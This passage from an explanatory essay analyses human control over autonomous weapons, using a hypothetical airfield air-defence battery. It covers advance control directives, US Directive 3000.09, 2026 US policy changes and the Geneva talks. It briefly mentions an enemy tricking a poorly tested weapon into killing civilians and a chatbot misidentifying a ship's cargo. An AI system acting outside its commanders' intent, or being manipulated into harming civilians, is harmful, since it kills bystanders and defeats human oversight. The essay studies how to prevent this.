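At the airfield, the engineer who wrote the firing rule and the lieutenant who knows who is flying each have only part of the understanding needed to foresee the shot. Either could sincerely accept responsibility and still fail to foresee it. The manufacturer could help by training the lieutenant, but it can't give him the engineer's years of experience.

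A more serious difficulty is that nobody has a good way to measure tracking, and any attempt is subject to the usual limits of testing. Somebody must also decide which reasons are relevant when the commander and the manufacturer disagree with each other or with the law. Devitt calls the word "meaningful" subjective and ambiguous, and the theory only partly removes the ambiguity.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of meaningful human control does not require anyone to manage the details, so it avoids a common objection. Hepworth and colleagues object that meaningful human control assumes a machine with little autonomy and a person who micromanages it, which is a fair criticism of direct control.

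### Command given in advance

Under meaningful human command, people make their decisions before the mission begins. Devitt models this on the advance care directive, in which patients set out how doctors should treat them when they can no longer decide. She proposes that the people in authority could similarly write an "advance control directive" for an autonomous system before they deploy it.

She wants this for three situations in which people cannot decide well in real time. A swarm may contain too many machines for one person to follow. A defence against cyberattack may act faster than anyone can think. An underwater vehicle on patrol may do so little for so long that its supervisor stops paying attention.

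Her remedy is to rehearse at a different speed. Officers would watch a slowed-down simulation of the fast defence, reasoning through each decision, and a speeded-up simulation of the slow patrol. Before writing the directive, they would also work with the system during its development, exercises and trials until they were confident that it could identify legitimate targets and that people would be held accountable for its use. At the airfield, the commander might spend an afternoon on 50 simulated nights, discover that the battery fires at damaged jets, and forbid automatic mode whenever one of her own aircraft is late.

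The officers' rehearsals should improve predictability in the situations they cover and give the officers a chance to notice where the machine's objective differs from theirs. The rehearsals take a great deal of time, and the officers may have to repeat them after each software update. Devitt acknowledges that her method leaves open the specific legal requirements, operational limits and risk assessments that each directive would need.

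The comparison with medicine is limited in two important ways, however. A patient who writes an advance directive accepts risks to herself, whereas a commander accepts them partly for other people, such as airliner passengers, who have not agreed to them. A doctor at the bedside can also interpret a patient's instructions when they do not fit her illness, but in a case that nobody rehearsed, the battery can rely only on the written text, which is another specification.

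Hepworth and colleagues would answer that a machine should work from the commander's intent as well as from detailed rules. They quote Australian military doctrine, under which "it is not possible to exercise mission command" without that intent. But they also reproduce the assessment that the answer to whether machines can use intent is "yes and no". By the doctrine's standard, then, a commander can exercise mission command over a machine only in contexts where it can use her intent, and she needs some way to identify those contexts.

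Their account of mission command also includes monitoring the situation and the force's progress. An advance directive can set the purpose, roles and constraints, but it cannot replace this monitoring. During a long patrol, someone can read a summary each morning and revise the orders, but in a 40-second attack, nobody learns that the orders were wrong until it is over, as Wiener warned.

### What the American directive requires

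US policy on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, includes requirements for each of the three properties, though it does not name them as a set. Testing must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will "function as anticipated" against an enemy who adapts, complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the intentions of the commander and operator, and be robust enough to minimise failures and their consequences. If the weapon cannot stay within that time and area, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

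The best-known clause requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revision of that year missed a chance to clear up ambiguities from the 2012 version, and the Arms Control Association made the same criticism of this phrase. Some flexibility is reasonable, because an operator has less room for judgement when a battery faces ten missiles than when a drone is looking for one lorry. But an officer cannot tell from the word "appropriate" whether he is allowed to leave his screen.

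The directive is also vague about reliability and predictability. The Department of Defense's official summary calls for demonstrated "appropriate performance, capability, reliability, effectiveness, and suitability under realistic conditions". The department's "Reliable" ethical principle calls for well-defined uses and for testing within those uses throughout a system's life. Neither passage sets a failure rate. The directive makes a senior official responsible for overseeing how minimum thresholds of risk and reliability are set, which is sensible because one number could hardly suit every weapon. The phrase "function as anticipated" does not specify who must anticipate how a system will function, or in how much detail.

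Most new autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A substantial change to the software, targets or surroundings can require a new review. Weapons that defend a staffed installation against sudden or massed attacks are exempt if they engage only materiel targets and an operator supervises them. The airfield's battery would apparently qualify while the lieutenant is at his screen. If the army planned for him to spend the night in a shelter, it would be hard to call the battery operator-supervised, and the exemption should no longer apply.

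The directive does not cover mines, cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons. Its requirements would therefore not apply to an agent that breaks into enemy networks or to the chatbot that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the reviews work. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or to which weapons. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a bill that would write some of the testing rules into law and require the department to report incidents to Congress. The bill does not define human judgement either.

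The rules may already be changing. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that. In *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, Edwards (2026) summarises his memorandum as a request for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable and controllable", terms that could support very strict or very loose rules. It is unclear whether the department met the early September deadline for the update.

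Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth a week after the order to ask how a hurried revision would affect the safeguards. Gallego (2026) was particularly worried that an enemy could trick a poorly tested weapon into killing civilians in an allied country so that the ally would expel American forces. If so, a machine's weakness could do harm beyond the immediate casualties, and the enemy would choose when to exploit it.

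Meanwhile, the armed forces are planning to delegate more to machines. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes targeting doctrine approved in April that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" instead of systems in which a person initiates them. This would be a move to supervisory control. The doctrine also states that fast wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, but that describes current practice and does not settle what the new doctrine will permit.

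### What the states agreed in Geneva

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, although the ordinary law of war applies to their use. States have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and in November 2026 its review conference had to decide what to do next. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year.

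The UN conference on autonomous weapons ended without a binding treaty. It gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on firmer rules. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that their effort failed at a conference where any one of the convention's 128 parties can block a decision. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding commitments.

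The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and pointed out that a binding treaty is still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and reminded governments that 163 states had supported a call for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before. Both are right about the text, but the experts' recommendations will go to states that decide by consensus, so the same governments can block a binding treaty in 2028.

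The delay gives the experts time to define their terms. Hepworth and colleagues note that the UN expert group has replaced "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but "context-appropriate" is ambiguous too. The ICRC still wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. To apply it, an inspector would need to know who must predict a weapon's behaviour, what the prediction must cover and how often it may be wrong. For example, a treaty could require that a trained commander be able to state, before activating a weapon, what kinds of object it may attack in the chosen area and hours, and that these statements prove correct in trials at a specified rate. A landmine would fail such a rule even if its mechanism is simple.

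### Combining the remedies

A commander can combine several of these methods, but one can weaken another. Limiting the battery to a 10-kilometre radius leaves the lieutenant time to answer only two questions before an attacker arrives. At 40 kilometres he could answer ten, but more stray aircraft would come within range. The commander might therefore let the battery track aircraft and send him queries about them out to 40 kilometres, but let it fire without an answer only within 10, if at all.

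| Remedy | Reliability | Predictability | Alignment of purposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on target, area and time | Better if they exclude hard cases | Better for outcomes | Unchanged, but less harm |
| Monitoring in use | Better once someone finds a decline | Keeps forecasts up to date | Better only if someone checks results against the purpose |
| Asking before acting | Better if the operator has time | Better for the person asked | Better only where the machine asks |
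| Design for teamwork | Better for operator and machine together | Better for the process | Unchanged, but easier to correct |
| Meaningful human control | Partly required by tracking | Required for at least one person | Required by tracking |
| Advance control directives | Unchanged, unless rehearsal finds faults | Better in rehearsed situations | Better as far as the orders foresee |
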